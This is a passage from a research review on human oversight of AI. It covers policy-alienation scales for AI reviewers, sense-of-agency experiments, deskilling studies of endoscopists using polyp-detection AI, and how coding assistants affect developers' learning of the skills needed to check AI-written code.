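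Willingness was more closely related to meaninglessness (−0.60) than to powerlessness (−0.38). Tummers suggests that professionals may care more about seeing the logic of a policy than about having influenced it. If this holds for AI oversight, consulting reviewers will help less than showing them that their checks catch problems.

The overall score can hide differences between the three kinds of powerlessness, which correlated with each other at only 0.19 to 0.29. A professional with no influence over the law might still have plenty of freedom with patients.

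The evidence is a decent start for a new scale, but it has gaps. Tummers chose the final items using the same answers he then reported as fitting the theory, and he recommended a second survey to confirm the structure. He tested the scale on one unpopular policy. All the links are between answers from a single questionnaire, and nobody observed whether the alienated professionals did the work differently.

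### Van Engen's five items

In *Developing a short measure of general policy alienation*, Van Engen (2017) shortened a 26-item adaptation of Tummers's scale so that researchers could fit it into surveys on other subjects. The short version measures disconnection from government policies in general, which may build up as one reform follows another.

Van Engen took the most representative item from each sub-dimension except tactical powerlessness and added a second item on societal meaninglessness. The strategic item is about whether professionals can influence national policy, and the operational item is about whether they have freedom in applying it. The other three are about whether policy achieves its social goal, whether it will do so in the long term, and whether it helps the respondent solve clients' problems.

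The evidence came from three samples of Dutch teachers and school leaders, with 1,183, 354 and 933 people. The first sample was used to choose the items and the other two to check them on new people, a stronger test than Tummers could make with one survey. Alpha was 0.70, 0.78 and 0.77. People with higher scores saw less value in a specific recent education programme (standardised coefficients of −0.51 and −0.44) and were a little less willing to implement future policies (−0.17 and −0.21). As one would hope, the scores had almost no relation to school size or to whether the school was public or private.

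Van Engen left out tactical powerlessness because the influence of a school and its leader seemed better measured separately, and because a six-item version that included it fitted the answers less well. That makes sense for studying teachers' attitudes to government, but tactical powerlessness may be the most useful part to measure in AI reviewers, because their employer usually decides how many cases they get, how long they have for each, and whether anybody acts on their objections.

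Short questionnaires are also less reliable for assessing individuals than for comparing groups. Van Engen cites simulations of clinical tests in which shorter versions more often led to wrong conclusions about whether a particular client had changed. An employer could use five items to compare two departments, but should not use them to decide which reviewer has lost interest.

### What would need re-validation for AI reviewers

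No published study appears to have used either version of the scale on people who review AI. The closest work uses broader measures of alienation from one's job. *The dark side of Gen-AI-assisted clinical work collaboration* (You, You and Owino, 2026) surveyed physicians and nurses at one Chinese hospital in three waves and matched the answers of 468. Those whose work involved more generative AI reported more work alienation, and alienated staff reported being ruder to colleagues from the other profession.

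You et al. suggest that clinicians feel less authorship of text that an AI has drafted, and that checking it for errors is a new burden. Both seem plausible. But AI use was not randomly assigned, and overloaded staff may both use AI more and feel more alienated. The survey also covered working with AI in general, so it can't isolate the effect of checking.

Küçükuncular and Ertugan (2025), in *Teaching in the AI Era*, applied Marx's theory to what they call an exploratory survey of 395 educators in Northern Cyprus, where schools and universities had only begun to adopt AI.

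For AI reviewers, Tummers's items would have to name the duty to review in place of "the policy", perhaps with a separate set of items about the AI. A reviewer has at least two things to be alienated from, the AI and the duty to check it. Someone who thinks the AI is excellent may find checking it pointless, while a colleague who thinks it is dangerous may find checking it the most worthwhile part of the job. If the items were only about the AI, the first reviewer would look engaged and the second alienated, which is the wrong way round for predicting who checks carefully.

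Other words in the template are also hard to apply to AI reviewers. "At the national level" makes sense for a reimbursement law but not for a system that head office bought from a vendor. The word "clients" suits a child-welfare caseworker, but a software engineer may never meet anyone who uses the code.

The scale has a less obvious gap in how it defines meaninglessness. Seeman used the term for people's lack of understanding of the events they are engaged in, while Tummers's items measure whether people see any benefit in the policy. A reviewer who depends on the AI may be quite sure that oversight is valuable but have no idea whether the answer on the screen is right, and none of the 23 items would detect this. Researchers could add items such as "I can usually tell when the AI is wrong", but they would then need to test whether the answers form a sixth group or merge with an existing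 one.

Van Engen's procedure is a good model for doing this. Researchers would define what reviewers might be alienated from, have reviewers and experts read the items, then survey one sample to choose among the items and another to check the result. Tummers relied on a rule of thumb that 300 responses are enough to develop a scale, so each sample would need several hundred reviewers, ideally from more than one occupation. Researchers would also need to test whether equally alienated people in different groups give the same answers, as Van Engen did for men and women. Otherwise a difference between radiologists and benefits officials might only reflect how they read the questions.

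They should also compare the scores with the reviewers' catch rates and false alarm rates. An employer that plants errors in the AI's output would have an objective record of how well people did the work, which neither Tummers nor Van Engen had.

A general scale of work alienation would need less rewording. *Navigating workplace uncertainty*, a study of nurses, used a 21-item scale that Mottaz developed in 1981. It includes statements like "I am not able to make changes regarding my job activities", which a reviewer could answer as written. But a general scale would be less precise, because a high score could come from the pay, the manager or the shifts as easily as from the AI.

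### Measuring the feeling of having caused something

Alienation builds up over months, but the sense of agency can change from one action to the next. Psychologists measure the sense of agency in two ways. The simpler is to ask people afterwards for their considered judgement, usually on a rating scale, of how far they felt in control or felt they caused the result.

The other method uses intentional binding, a quirk of time perception. When people choose to press a key and a tone follows, they tend to experience the press and the tone as closer together than they really were. When somebody else moves their finger, the effect disappears or reverses. Researchers can therefore ask people to estimate the delay and treat a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger feeling of agency. People don't have to think about control to make the estimate, so they are less likely to give the answer that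 sounds right.

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used both methods on a simulated flight task. Thirteen people from a French aerospace laboratory, none of them expert at controlling an aircraft, watched a plane follow its route. When another aircraft got in the way, the participant or the computer chose a new heading, entered it and engaged it. The computer did none of these steps in the first condition, chose the heading in the second, chose and entered it in the third, and did all three steps in the fourth. Participants then saw a message saying whether the conflict was resolved, and estimated the delay between the command being engaged and the message appearing.

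Their estimates grew longer with each step of automation, although the real delays were the same. This effect was clear for delays of 1.5 and 2.25 seconds but not for 0.75 seconds. Their ratings of how much they had caused the manoeuvre fell with each step.

The third condition is the most relevant to AI reviewers because the participant only pressed a button to engage what the computer had prepared. Participants felt less responsible for the result than when they had entered the same kind of command themselves, even though nothing happened until they pressed the button. The study was small, with nine trials per condition. Participants also contributed less as automation increased, so their feelings matched their actual role. The experiment did not test whether a stronger feeling of control goes with better performance, though Berberian and colleagues planned to do so.

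Some researchers think losing the sense of agency does affect performance. According to *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, this loss is one proposed explanation for why operators fail to retake control when automated equipment breaks down. But the same failures would be expected if the operators were out of practice, which is Bainbridge's explanation.

In more recent experiments, the two measures gave different results. In *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026), 50 people played a simple online game in which a ghost moved left or right to win or lose points. In one condition, players chose the direction with an arrow key. In the other, they pressed the space bar and the computer picked the direction at random. In both conditions, the computer spoke the direction aloud before the ghost moved.

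Players' time estimates showed binding between the key press and the computer's voice, but none between the voice and the ghost's movement, whether or not they had chosen the direction. But when asked afterwards, players who had picked the direction mostly said they had caused the movement, while players who had pressed the space bar mostly said they hadn't.

A reviewer who clicks "approve" on whatever the AI proposes seems closer to the space-bar players, while one who writes the correction is closer to the players with arrow keys. Didion and colleagues recommend that designers add friction so that people stop and consider their responsibility before giving an instruction. This is reasonable, but they only tested a ghost moving left or right, and they caution that the results may not apply to more serious decisions.

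In *Influence of AI Behavior on Human Moral decisions, Agency, and Responsibility*, military cadets played drone operators who had to decide whether to attack when civilians or property might be at risk. According to the version published in 2025, the cadets reported less responsibility when they had support from either of two AI systems. The implicit measure of agency rose in morally difficult situations. So an operator might be strongly engaged in a hard decision and still, when asked, attribute some of the responsibility to the AI.

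Researchers still disagree about whether binding measures agency at all. *Forced Yet Free* (2026) cites one article titled "Intentional binding is unrelated to action intention" and another reporting no evidence that "intentional" binding exists. Some psychologists think people perceive causes and effects as close together in time, whoever did the causing. *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* reports that binding reflected the sense of agency when two people acted together but not when a person acted with a computer, which is the case that matters here. *Intentional binding decreases during learning* (Seghezzi, Parés-Pujolràs and Haggard, 2025) found that in some learning tasks, binding weakened as people learned when to act. An experienced reviewer might therefore show less binding than a beginner for reasons unrelated to feeling powerless.

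Binding experiments are also hard to apply in practice because they use delays of up to a few seconds, while an official who approves a benefit claim won't see the result that quickly and may never see it. *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency* adds that the usual measures look at actions and their outcomes, while generative AI often influences people earlier, when they are still making up their minds. For most employers, a few plain questions after a batch of cases would be more useful than a laboratory measure of time perception.

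### What overseers want from the job

Questionnaires can show that reviewers are unhappy without showing what to change. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* addressed this problem through work design, the study of how a job's content and organisation affect the people who do it. The researchers recruited twelve people with grading experience in computer science or psychology and gave each of them 20 minutes to oversee an AI that had marked 82 student answers.

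Most participants began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their mark with the AI's. They soon decided this was hopeless because it took as much effort as marking without the AI. Participants reported feeling frustrated, bored or useless. One looked for answers the AI had given full marks, since errors there seemed easiest to find, and then felt bad about taking points away from students. Another participant in the same group looked for students the AI might have failed unfairly, and had a better experience.

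The researchers compared these reactions with the SMART model, which holds that good work is stimulating, allows mastery and autonomy, connects people with others, and makes tolerable demands. They used the model to derive twelve considerations for designers, including varied cases, feedback on what an intervention changed, freedom to choose how to check, and contact with other overseers. The participants' own designs put borderline cases in a separate area and let graders share odd answers with each other. One participant wanted to start with the answers the AI was least confident about, "where they need me most".

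Two of the groups left out the button for accepting or rejecting each test because it tempted them to re-grade everything. Removing it might make the role clearer and the work less tedious, but it might also let more errors through, since nobody has to look at any particular answer. Some participants wanted the AI to appear as a friendly colleague with whom they could discuss a mark and share responsibility. The researchers warn that this could encourage bias and over-reliance.

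The study had twelve participants and one short task, so it offers ideas to try more than evidence of what works. The workshops recorded how the work felt and what people wanted, but did not test whether the new designs helped anyone find more errors.

### When feeling in control and being in control come apart

An invented example shows why an employer would need to measure both the feeling and the performance.

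Suppose a benefits office has four reviewers who each check 400 decisions by an AI, including 40 in which the office has planted errors. Each reviewer wrongly rejects 9 of the 360 correct decisions, a false alarm rate of 2.5%, so they differ only in how many errors they stop. They also fill in a version of Tummers's scale re-validated for people who review AI decisions. All the scores below are made up.

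| Invented reviewer | Operational powerlessness (1–5) | Overall alienation (1–5) | Errors stopped (of 40) | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amira | 1.5 | 1.6 | 34 | 85% |
| Ben | 1.3 | 1.5 | 8 | 20% |
| Carla | 4.3 | 4.2 | 32 | 80% |
| Dev | 4.5 | 4.4 | 6 | 15% |

Ben feels more in control than anyone else. He chooses the order of his files and rewrites the AI's letters in his own style, but he rarely checks the income figures, where most of the errors are. Carla checks them carefully. The office corrects every decision she rejects but never tells her, so she has concluded that her work makes no difference.

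A manager who looked only at the questionnaire would worry about Carla and Dev and leave Ben alone. If the manager looked only at catch rates, there would be no reason to worry about Carla, and her resignation might come as a surprise. The two alienated reviewers stop 47.5% of the errors on average and the other two stop 52.5%, so the alienation score is almost no help in identifying who does the job well in this office. Nobody knows how strongly alienation and catch rates are related among real reviewers.

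The four reviewers need different things. Ben should see the errors he missed. Carla should see what happened to the errors she stopped, which would take the office little effort. Dev is harder to help, because he may have stopped checking after he lost faith in the work, or lost faith because he could never find any errors. Repeating both measurements every few months would show which of the two tended to change first, and whether Carla's catch rate eventually fell after her morale did.

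## Colonoscopy doctors working without the AI they are used to

In a colonoscopy, a doctor (an endoscopist) passes a flexible camera through the large bowel to look for growths called polyps. Some polyps, known as adenomas, can turn into cancer, so the doctor usually removes them during the examination. Hospitals judge endoscopists by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to get bowel cancer later.

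Many hospitals now have AI that draws a box around anything in the live colonoscopy video that looks like a polyp. The doctor decides whether each box marks a real polyp and still has to find any polyps the AI misses, so the doctor is overseeing the AI as well as using it.

Colonoscopy is one of the best jobs for measuring how well people perform without AI, because hospitals already track a result that matters to patients and researchers can compare the same doctors with the AI on and off.

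### The Polish study

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres taking part in a randomised trial of AI. The centres installed a detector in late 2021, and from then on it came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months or so before the installation with those done without AI in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the AI arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

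The 19 doctors were very experienced. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had been practising for 27.6 years on average.

Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), about a fifth of the original rate. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been (0.53 to 0.89). Only four of the doctors raised their rate.

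The other outcomes did not change significantly. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43 (p = 0.071). Advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06 per examination, and the doctors found six cancers before and eight after. If the doctors were missing more growths, the additional ones were probably mostly small. But advanced adenomas were so rare that their rate could have risen or fallen by almost half without the study detecting it.

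On days when the AI was on, the doctors found adenomas in 186 of 734 patients, or 25.3%. That is slightly better than the 22.4% when it was off, though the difference could be chance. It is also no better than the 28.4% they found on their own a few months earlier (adjusted odds ratio 0.80, 0.63 to 1.02). One possible explanation is that the software can only mark what the camera shows, so it can miss adenomas when a doctor spends less time looking behind the folds of the bowel.

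### Whether the AI caused the fall

The other explanation is that something unrelated to the AI lowered detection that winter, on all days alike. The trial randomised days after the installation, but it couldn't randomise whether a day fell before or after it. The study also had no group of similar doctors who never got the AI, which would have shown whether detection rates were falling anyway.

Men's share of the patients rose from 38.0% to 45.4% between the two periods. Over the whole study, doctors found adenomas in 30.2% of men and 22.6% of women, so the extra men should have raised the detection rate by about 0.6 points (7.4% of the 7.6-point gap). The change therefore hides part of the fall in detection, as Budzyń and colleagues point out. They add that more patients had sedation in the second period, which usually raises detection too, but sedation made almost no difference in their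 own data.

They say less about age, which has the opposite effect to sex. The median age was 62 before and 59 after, and doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over but only 14.8% of younger ones. A three-point drop in the share of older patients would cancel out the effect of sex. Explaining the whole fall would require a drop of nearly 30 points, which is hard to reconcile with those medians. Adjusting for both age and sex changed the odds ratio only from 0.70 to 0.69.

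However, researchers can only adjust for what was recorded, and the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of the patients. This matters because Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. These patients may well differ from earlier ones in ways that age and sex don't capture. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggested that the doctors may simply have been busier or more tired. But the new patients partly replaced screening patients, so the total workload may have grown much less than those figures suggest. The review *Augmentation or erosion*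 adds seasonal variation as another possible cause.

The most serious gap is the missing withdrawal times. Doctors do most of their searching during withdrawal, as they slowly pull the camera back out, and those who hurry find less. In the commentary *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Stanford gastroenterologist Zhou (2025) notes that a change in withdrawal time could have affected the results a good deal. She also doubts how well the results apply to American doctors, whose target detection rate is 35%.

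Detection fell most at the two centres where it had been highest, by 8.4 points from 29.4% and by 12.1 points from 39.7%. Budzyń and colleagues mention regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. This could explain why the better centres fell further, but it doesn't explain the overall fall, because the weaker centres should then have improved, and detection fell at all four centres.

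So the fall is unlikely to be chance, and the recorded patient mix does not explain it. The AI is therefore a plausible cause, but the disruption to screening makes it impossible to be confident.

Budzyń and colleagues also conclude that if doctors who use AI get worse without it, a trial that uses the same doctors in both groups will exaggerate the AI's benefit, because the comparison group is doing worse than normal. This is a fair worry, but the effect can't explain all of the benefit measured in trials. *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, in GI & Hepatology News, describes a study of American veterans' hospitals in which 42 randomly chosen facilities received AI detectors and 97 did not. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the facilities with detectors and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at those without. The facilities without detectors had not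 been given any to become dependent on, so dependence cannot have produced the difference of about five points.

### No decline in Japan

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors at one Japanese hospital for three years. Half of the hospital's examination rooms had AI detectors, so doctors regularly worked both with and without them. Matching patients for age, sex and similar factors left 2,356 examinations with AI and 2,356 without. A conference abstract on the same study, *Impact of Computer-Aided Detection on Endoscopists' Learning Curve for Adenoma Detection* (Misawa, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), reports a detection rate of 40.5% with AI and 32.4% without.

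The researchers tracked unaided work over time with a running score that rises when doctors find fewer adenomas than an agreed standard and falls when they find more. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the AI was introduced did increasingly well without it. Those who had started below 25% showed no significant change.

This is the opposite of the Polish result, but it has a similar weakness. No doctors went without AI for the three years, so the better ones might have improved just as much from practice. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls the findings reassuring but notes that the study covered a single hospital and that developers of the AI were on the research team. (The editorial also describes the Polish decline as worst among less experienced doctors, which is wrong, since all 19 were experienced.)

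In a letter to the journal, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) pointed out that doctors in the Japanese data found more high-grade adenomas and more than twice the rate of invasive cancers in the group without AI. Henry and East suggested that the AI's boxes may distract doctors, who focus on tiny harmless growths and miss the dangerous ones.

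In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura's team confirmed the rates, 4.6% against 3.0% for high-grade adenomas and 1.8% against 0.7% for cancers, but stressed that the numbers were small. The cancers averaged 20.6 mm across, and the team thought detecting growths of that size was unlikely to depend on AI help. They thought it more likely that the two groups of patients differed in some way that the matching had missed.

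The counts in the reply weaken the criticism further. Doctors found 79 high-grade adenomas in 2,356 patients without AI (3.4%) and 72 in the same number with it (3.1%), which is hardly a difference. The published percentages seem to be shares of all the growths found, and the AI group's share looks low partly because its doctors found so many small ones. The difference in cancers is harder to dismiss, with 31 found without AI (1.3% of patients) and 16 with it (0.7%). Poor matching still seems a better explanation than distraction, because a doctor would have to be very distracted to overlook a two-centimetre tumour. But if the two groups were poorly matched for cancer, they may have been poorly matched in other ways too.

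In the reply, Okumura's team also cited three recent studies of deskilling, including the Polish one and Takasu and colleagues' 2025 retrospective study of AI's benefits and drawbacks. The team thought the studies differed too much in period, population and method to settle the question.

### Taking the AI away in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test so far of whether any harm lasts. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study and the Japanese abstract, so the disagreement is not between rival research groups. Thirteen Norwegian doctors worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again, performing 5,013 examinations in all. The researchers counted the examinations that found at least one polyp the doctor estimated to be 5 mm or larger.

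| Norwegian doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while it was on. Afterwards, neither they nor the experienced doctors did significantly better or worse than at the start. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio between the first and last phases was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. That is compatible with a modest decline, but not with one as large as in Poland, where the odds ratio was 0.69.

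Pedersen and colleagues think the two results may be compatible. When the researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. The harm might therefore be real but temporary.

The Norwegian and Polish results may also differ because the Norwegian measure excludes polyps under 5 mm, and the Polish doctors may have been missing mainly small ones. The AI also didn't raise the experienced Norwegian doctors' detection rate while it was on, so they may never have relied on it enough to become dependent.

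### Doctors who trained with AI

One small study suggests that training with AI does not stop doctors from learning to work without it, which is the worry with trainees. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three doctors who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it, using each doctor's first 1,000 unaided examinations after training. The AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, and the others in 30.3%. The AI-trained doctors also found more sessile lesions, a flatter kind of growth that is easy to miss (12.5% against 7.1%).

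Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that false alarms may be good for beginners, because a trainee who has to check every box the AI draws learns to look closely. The AI-trained doctors did spend about a minute longer on withdrawal, although withdrawal times were missing for 38% of examinations.

The study has 6,000 patients but too few doctors, only six. Newly trained endoscopists vary widely. Orzeszko and colleagues cite earlier work in which trainees' detection rates ranged from 14% to 36%. If doctors' rates typically lie about six percentage points from the average, two randomly chosen groups of three would differ by five points or more over a quarter of the time. The six doctors also had different mentors, and nobody recorded how well they were doing during training.

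An editorial on the veterans' study, reported in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026), takes the gloomier view that AI could be a crutch for trainees and hide their lack of skill until they have to work without it. A sample of six doctors is too small to settle whether this happens.

### Lost skill and lowered effort

If the AI did cause the Polish decline, the doctors may have become less able to spot polyps, or they may have been as able as ever but searched less carefully. The detection rate can't distinguish between these explanations because it depends on both skill and care.

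Osmani doubted that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought the doctors might have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues similarly suggest that doctors who get used to AI may become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they make decisions without it.

One experiment tracked people's eyes while they watched colonoscopy videos. Their gaze travelled a shorter distance when an AI detector was on, perhaps because they were waiting for it to draw a box on the screen. The experiment does not show whether people keep searching this way once the AI is off.

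Budzyń and colleagues also mention a mammography experiment in which readers found less when they expected AI support, as though they had a safety net. But the Polish doctors could see that no boxes were appearing on their screens, so any safety-net effect must have come from habits formed on days with the AI. Another expert quoted by the Science Media Centre saw automation bias in the result, but that term doesn't quite fit, because without the AI the doctors had no advice to accept and couldn't take the absence of a box as a sign that nothing was there.

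Some evidence from outside medicine also points to reduced effort. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. People who had been helped by AI did worse and were more likely to give up once they had to work alone. A doctor can't abandon a tedious colonoscopy, but she can put in less effort by withdrawing the camera a little faster.

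Researchers could tell the two apart with data that none of the colonoscopy studies collected in full.

| What to measure | If doctors lost skill | If doctors made less effort |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting polyps on recorded video, in a test the doctors take seriously | Worse than before the AI | About as good as before |
| Withdrawal time, and how much of the bowel wall the camera shows | May not change | Shorter and less complete |
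| Unaided work when doctors know a colleague will re-examine the patient | Stays poor | Improves at once |
| Unaided work after the AI has gone for good | Recovers slowly, with practice | Probably recovers quickly |

When a second examination finds a polyp that the first doctor missed, researchers could also check a recording of the first examination to see whether the polyp ever appeared on her screen. If it never appeared, she didn't move the camera carefully enough. If it did, an eye tracker could show whether she never looked at it or looked at it without recognising it, which would suggest a loss of skill.

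The cleanest study would randomly assign doctors, rather than patients, to work with or without AI for a year and repeat these tests every few months. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which doctors switch between working with and without AI.

For now, the evidence fits reduced effort somewhat better than lost skill. The change came quickly, in doctors with decades of practice, and no similar change remained in Norway once the AI was gone. If doctors have lost skill, a hospital needs to give them regular unaided practice, but if they are just trying less hard, it may only need to show them their own unaided detection rates and withdrawal times.

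### How well doctors oversee the detector

All these studies count what doctors found, alone or with the AI. Overseeing the detector means noticing when it boxes something that is not a polyp or fails to box a real one.

Doctors get plenty of practice with the first kind. In *When AI Meets Expertise*, Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026) cite studies that counted 26 or 27 false alarms per examination, most of them very brief. They interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists about how they dealt with these alarms. Early-career doctors often responded to every box. Mid-career doctors did their own searching and had learned which boxes to ignore. Most late-career doctors found the boxes so distracting that they stopped using the AI.

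These accounts come from a few people, and nobody checked whether the ignored boxes were false. They also don't fit easily with the Polish result, because the Polish doctors had the long experience that seems to make people distrust the detector, although in Poland the AI turned on automatically.

The number of harmless growths doctors remove is the closest measure of how often they accept a false alarm. It is a rough one, since a careful doctor may remove a doubtful growth and let the laboratory decide. The review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* reports that this number rises by roughly 11% to 39% with AI. But in the veterans' hospitals, doctors took about as many samples of harmless tissue with the AI as without it.

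The second kind of mistake is more dangerous, and a good detection rate can hide it. Suppose 100 adenomas pass in front of the camera. A doctor working alone would notice 75, and the detector marks 90. If she removes everything it marks and finds half of the other ten, she finds 95 in total. If she stops looking outside the boxes it draws, she finds 90. Her hospital would be pleased with either result, since both are much better than 75, but in the second case her catch rate for the detector's misses is zero instead of 50%.

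The Polish figures can't show whether anything like this happened. A doctor whose unaided detection rate has fallen by a fifth may still be good at finding the polyps that the AI misses, if people see those easily. If they are hard for people to see too, she may never have caught many of them. A hospital could find out by recording examinations done without AI and running the detector on the videos afterwards. It could then count the polyps that the doctor removed and the software failed to mark, which are the ones it still needs her to find. Repeating this every year would show whether she was finding fewer of them.

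## Software developers who must check code they did not write

The colonoscopy doctors had learned to find polyps long before they worked with AI. Many software developers now use AI while still learning to program, and their employers expect them to check the code it writes. These developers may never learn the skills they need to check it.

Code is easier to check than most work, because a developer can run it and write tests that compare its output with the right answer. But tests cover only the cases somebody thought of, so somebody still has to read the code, or at least know what could be wrong with it.

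### A trial with an unfamiliar library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, report a randomised trial run at the AI company Anthropic. They gave 52 developers two tasks using Trio, a Python library (a package of ready-made code) that helps a program do several things at once, such as printing a timer every second while other functions run. The developers knew Python but not Trio. Half had an AI assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and would write a full solution if asked. The other half worked without AI.

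Everyone had up to 35 minutes for the tasks and then took a quiz without AI. They knew the quiz was coming, but the researchers had told them to work as fast as they could.

The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group averaged 67% (p = 0.01). The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

The gap was largest on debugging questions, which asked people to find an error in code and explain it. The quiz also tested whether people could tell what code does and whether they understood the ideas behind Trio. Overseers need all of these skills, but debugging is closest to their job. A developer can follow every line of a program without noticing that one is wrong. If she notices the error but can't work out its cause, she can't tell whether the AI's next attempt fixes it or only hides it. Poor debugging skills can lower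 her catch rate, and they can also raise her false alarm rate by leading her to reject code that looks odd but is correct.

Developers without AI made more mistakes, including some about how Trio works, and had to fix them on their own. Shen and Tamkin think these developers learned to debug by doing so. That is plausible, but the trial did not test it separately.

Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but a table in the paper's first version lists more than half of them as having at least seven years of coding experience, though Shen and Tamkin later corrected typing errors in that table. Whatever the participants' experience, the trial is about failure to form a new skill and doesn't show that anyone lost a skill they already had.

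### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| What the participants did | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
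| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Relied on the AI to debug or verify their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The twelve people in the first three rows averaged 69% on the quiz, about the same as the group without AI. This doesn't establish that developers can use AI without learning less as long as they ask for explanations, because participants chose for themselves how to use it. Someone who already understood this kind of programming would probably ask better questions and also score higher. The four who relied on the AI for debugging may have done so because they were already struggling.

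The comparison with the group without AI is also unfair, because Shen and Tamkin used quiz results to separate the high-scoring patterns from the low-scoring ones. The better-scoring half of the group without AI would also beat that group's average. The 86% comes from two people. Anthropic makes no causal claim about the six patterns. Testing whether a pattern affects scores would require telling randomly chosen developers to use the AI in that way.

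### How far the result goes

In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the software engineer Goedecke points out that half of the AI users spent most of their time retyping the AI's code by hand. The other AI users were 25% faster. He also wonders why the researchers chose a model as old as GPT-4o. He accepts that the AI users learned less, but argues that companies pay engineers to deliver working software, and that people who finish more tasks may learn more in total even if each task teaches them less.

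If AI users learn 75% as much from each task, as Goedecke supposes, they would have to do a third more tasks to learn as much overall. The quiz scores happen to fit his guess, since the AI group's 50 is about 75% of the other group's 67. But the AI group took about 23 minutes and the other group 25, which allows only about 9% more tasks, so in the same time the AI group would have learned roughly 80% as much. At Goedecke's faster speed, they would come close to breaking even. This assumes that learning adds up from one task to the next, and Goedecke suspects that nothing replaces working through code by hand. With newer coding agents, developers work faster but also write less of the code, so the balance could go either way.

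Another critique, the blog post *Opinionated Read*, objects that a quiz taken minutes after the task is weak evidence of what people will remember in a week. That is fair, and the gap might grow or shrink with time. The post also notes that the least experienced developers were much faster with AI and did not do significantly worse on the quiz. But the paper's table lists only four participants with three years of coding experience or less, far too few to show that AI does not lower beginners' scores.

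The trial also tested people's knowledge of a library, but an overseer has to understand a particular program. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested that kind of understanding with 54 computer science students, who each built a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web page. The researchers randomly gave them either an agent that edited their code directly or a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets, so students with the chatbot had to write the code themselves.

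The agent users met more of the requirements and finished sooner, but they scored much lower on questions about what their own code contained and what its parts were for. They did about as well as the others on questions about what would happen if a piece of code changed. The agent had shown them each edit to accept or reject and summarised its work, so they could have reviewed it. Students who accepted edits automatically tended to understand less.

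Beginners using the agent handed in code as accurate as more skilled students' code, but they understood less of it. A manager who looked only at the finished code could not tell which students were able to check the next piece.

Neither experiment measured how many of an AI's errors developers catch during review. Researchers could measure this by planting errors in AI-written code and comparing developers who had learned with AI to those who had learned without it.

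### The paradox of supervision

Anthropic surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them for *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025). Respondents used the company's AI model, Claude, in about 60% of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of it. They still actively checked most of the rest.

The company's researchers describe a "paradox of supervision". Using Claude well requires supervising it, which takes the coding skills that people may lose by using it too much. Bainbridge saw a similar problem in automated plants. One engineer worried less about being unable to program alone than about losing the ability to use AI safely. A security engineer recalled Claude proposing a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way", and thought that only someone with experience would have seen the problem.

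The interviews also suggest how the skill might fade. An engineer who tracks down a difficult bug by hand learns how the system works by reading a lot of code and documentation that turns out to be irrelevant to the bug. Claude can go straight to the bug, so the engineer may miss that learning. More than half of those surveyed used Claude every day for debugging, the skill that suffered most in the trial. Junior staff also asked senior colleagues fewer questions, though one senior engineer thought the juniors got better answers from Claude.

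Some engineers deliberately practise without AI. One occasionally does a task by hand to stay sharp, despite knowing that Claude could do it. Nobody measured whether this is enough.

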